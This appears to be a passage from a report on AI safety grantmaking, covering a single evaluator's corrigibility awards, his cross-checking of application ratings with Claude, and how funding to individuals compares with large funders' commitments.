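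The same awards are weaker evidence about whether naming a topic draws researchers to it. Three of the eight went to people who had already worked on corrigibility, two to people who had done other alignment research, and three to people whose backgrounds were further from the topic. But Harms preferred outsiders who had shown an interest in corrigibility before he announced the fund, so the winners reflect his preferences as well as the effect of the call. The UK Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI. This shows broad interest, but an applicant from an institution with little connection to alignment may already work on a related topic.

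### One evaluator's choices

Harms's awards also fit the prediction that a single evaluator produces variety. A panel might have agreed to fund fewer of these people, but no panel judged the same applications.

Harms got a second opinion from an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, which read 93 applications using a draft of his criteria. He and Claude gave the same rating 73% of the time, but Harms points out that rejecting every application would have matched his ratings more often. In about a fifth of cases, one saw promise and the other did not. After looking again, Harms accepted Claude's view in roughly two-thirds of these cases. His first impressions were therefore not very stable, though only the projects' results could show whether changing his mind improved the choices.

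### Where the money went

Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot show roughly how much money reaches individuals and small projects. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $3 for every $100 that Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. In 2025 this fell to about 30 cents, because the fund shrank while Coefficient doubled its commitments. In 2026, counting BlueDot's published total, the two had given about $1 for every $100 that Coefficient expected to commit over the year.

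These ratios are imprecise because Coefficient made its own grants to people changing careers until September 2026, and BlueDot also funds biosecurity. But correcting for this would not close the gap. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution alone is about 17 times BlueDot's published total of $9.2 million, which excludes BlueDot's newer Seed Grants.

A shortage of staff time is only one possible reason. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank partly because grants to individuals were legally awkward, and Coefficient has said that it wants to found and expand organisations. BlueDot copes with the shortage by using short forms and deciding quickly, but Harms's experience suggests that judging research proposals takes longer. To give away $132,000, he read every application, spent about 13 hours checking his ratings with Claude, and interviewed some of the finalists.
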